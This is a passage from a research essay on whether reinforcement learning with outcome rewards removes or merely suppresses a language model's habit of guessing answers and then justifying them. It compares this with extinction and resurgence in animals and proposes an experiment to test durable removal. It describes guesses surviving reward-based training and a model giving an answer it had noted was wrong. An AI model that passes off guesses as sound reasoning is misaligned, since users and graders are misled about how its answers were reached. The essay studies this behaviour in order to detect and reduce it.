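Shenfeld and colleagues prove that when rewards are 1 or 0, and some further conditions hold, training ends at the policy with the smallest D among those that always answer correctly. The table shows the result for the original mixture of attempts at the cubic problem.

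| Policy | Guess, sound, wrong | D |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0 |
| Same mixture without the wrong attempts | 71%, 29%, 0% | 0.36 |
| Only guesses | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.69 |
| Only sound attempts | 0%, 100%, 0% | 1.61 |

The closest correct policy keeps the original ratio of five guesses to two sound attempts. The policy a developer would want, which makes only sound attempts, is the furthest away.

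The proof treats training as repeatedly discarding the wrong outputs and fitting the model to the rest. The simple model with three logits is even less favourable to sound reasoning. When its average updates have reduced wrong attempts to 5%, correct guesses make up about 79% of attempts and sound ones 16%. In both cases, correct guesses survive training with an outcome reward. A bonus would change this, because a guess would no longer earn the highest reward, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

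On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the model only on its own correct answers, and it stayed about as close to its starting point as the GRPO model did. A method that penalized wrong answers from another model moved it much further, so penalties weren't what kept the GRPO model close. A reward-only scheme therefore probably preserves about as much of the original model as one with penalties. Shenfeld and colleagues measured useful skills, not bad habits, but it's hard to see why training would preserve only the useful ones.

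Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training on school arithmetic. They planted errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. A probe that scores 0.5 does no better than chance, and one that scores 1 perfectly separates the correct solutions from the altered ones.

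For this kind of error, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, with no clear trend. Another probe distinguished early versions of the model from late ones with a score of 0.93 using activity at the final answer, but did little better than chance using activity at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the training changed what the model outputs more than how it represents mistakes.

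This fits the idea of a wrapper, but there was little change to explain, since accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The first measurement also came after 200 training steps, so the comparison would miss any earlier change inside the model. In the models that Cui and colleagues studied, most of the improvement happened in the first 200 updates. A model can also represent an error without using that information. In the guessed attempt at the cubic, for example, the model wrote that its result couldn't be right and gave the answer anyway.

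### Which parallels hold for models

Dependence on context has the most support. When Ding and colleagues penalized flawed reasoning in mathematics, it became much rarer on competition problems but hardly changed on multiple-choice science questions. This resembles an animal dropping a habit in one chamber but keeping it in another, although the difference may also arise because guessing is more rewarding when there are only four options.

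It is hard to know in advance whether a change in subject, wording or answer format counts as a different context for a model. The same difficulty arises with animals. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* that pigeons have to learn which features of a situation matter.

Further training can also bring habits back, as it did with the plot twists, but it doesn't always. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies cases in which fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour also brings out another. The researchers first trained the model against examples of the second behaviour, using a method that lowers their probability. Later fine-tuning still produced the first behaviour, but the second appeared in 0% of responses. Suppression can therefore survive some later training. But the later training didn't reward the second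 behaviour directly, so the result doesn't show that the behaviour was gone. The method also works only if developers know which behaviour to suppress.

Resurgence has a partial counterpart in fine-tuning. Suppose a bonus has reduced guessing to 10% of attempts, and the model uses algebra for the rest. Guesses succeed 80% of the time and algebra 50%. If the developer drops the bonus, the average reward is 0.53, so guessing has an advantage of +0.27 and algebra −0.03, and guessing becomes more common again. But if the model has meanwhile learned to succeed with algebra 90% of the time, the average is 0.89. Guessing then has an advantage of −0.09 and keeps declining even without the bonus.

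Animals show resurgence even when the old behaviour brings no reward. In this example, guessing returns only because it brings more reward than algebra, so its return is more like reacquisition. The example also suggests that a developer should keep the bonus until the sound method succeeds more often than guessing.

Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart in a model whose weights are fixed. Given the same prompt and software, the model assigns the same probabilities next month as it does today. A new date in the prompt or a badly configured server might change its behaviour, but these are changes of context.

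### A test for removal

A practical definition of removal is that the model guesses no more often, and relearns guessing no faster, than a similar model that never had the habit. We can't define removal as making guesses impossible, because the softmax gives every output a probability above zero.

Such a model is hard to find because ordinary language models already guess. Researchers can instead add a habit themselves. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) does this with other kinds of bad behaviour. It fine-tunes models to misbehave, tries to suppress the behaviour with several methods, including GRPO, and then trains the models further. Some of this training uses the data that caused the behaviour, and some uses ordinary reasoning problems.

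To apply this to guessing, researchers could fine-tune a copy of a model to choose an answer first and justify it afterwards. They would then train both the copy and the original with the outcome reward and the bonus, until both guessed equally rarely on problems like those in training. A grader can miss a smoothly written guess, so researchers should also cut off the reasoning early, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did, and check whether the model has already settled on its answer.

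The researchers could next reword the instructions, ask for short answers, or switch from algebra to multiple-choice science questions. If the copy guesses more than the original in these conditions, the bonus suppressed the added habit only in situations similar to training.

If both models still guess equally rarely, the researchers would continue training them without the bonus. This training could use only the outcome reward, unrelated programming tasks, or a few guessed solutions as examples. Suppose the copy needs 50 updates on the guessed solutions before it guesses in 30% of its attempts, and the original needs 500. The copy has then kept much of the habit, even though the two models guessed equally rarely before this training.

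However, a copy with collapsed entropy might relearn guessing slowly only because it learns everything slowly. Petrenko and colleagues found that models with little entropy left were poor at learning a second task. Teaching both models an unrelated habit would show whether this is the cause. The researchers would also need many more than 16 outputs per measurement. With 1,000 attempts, a guessing rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. They should also repeat the whole procedure several times, because chance early in training can decide which habit a model settles on.
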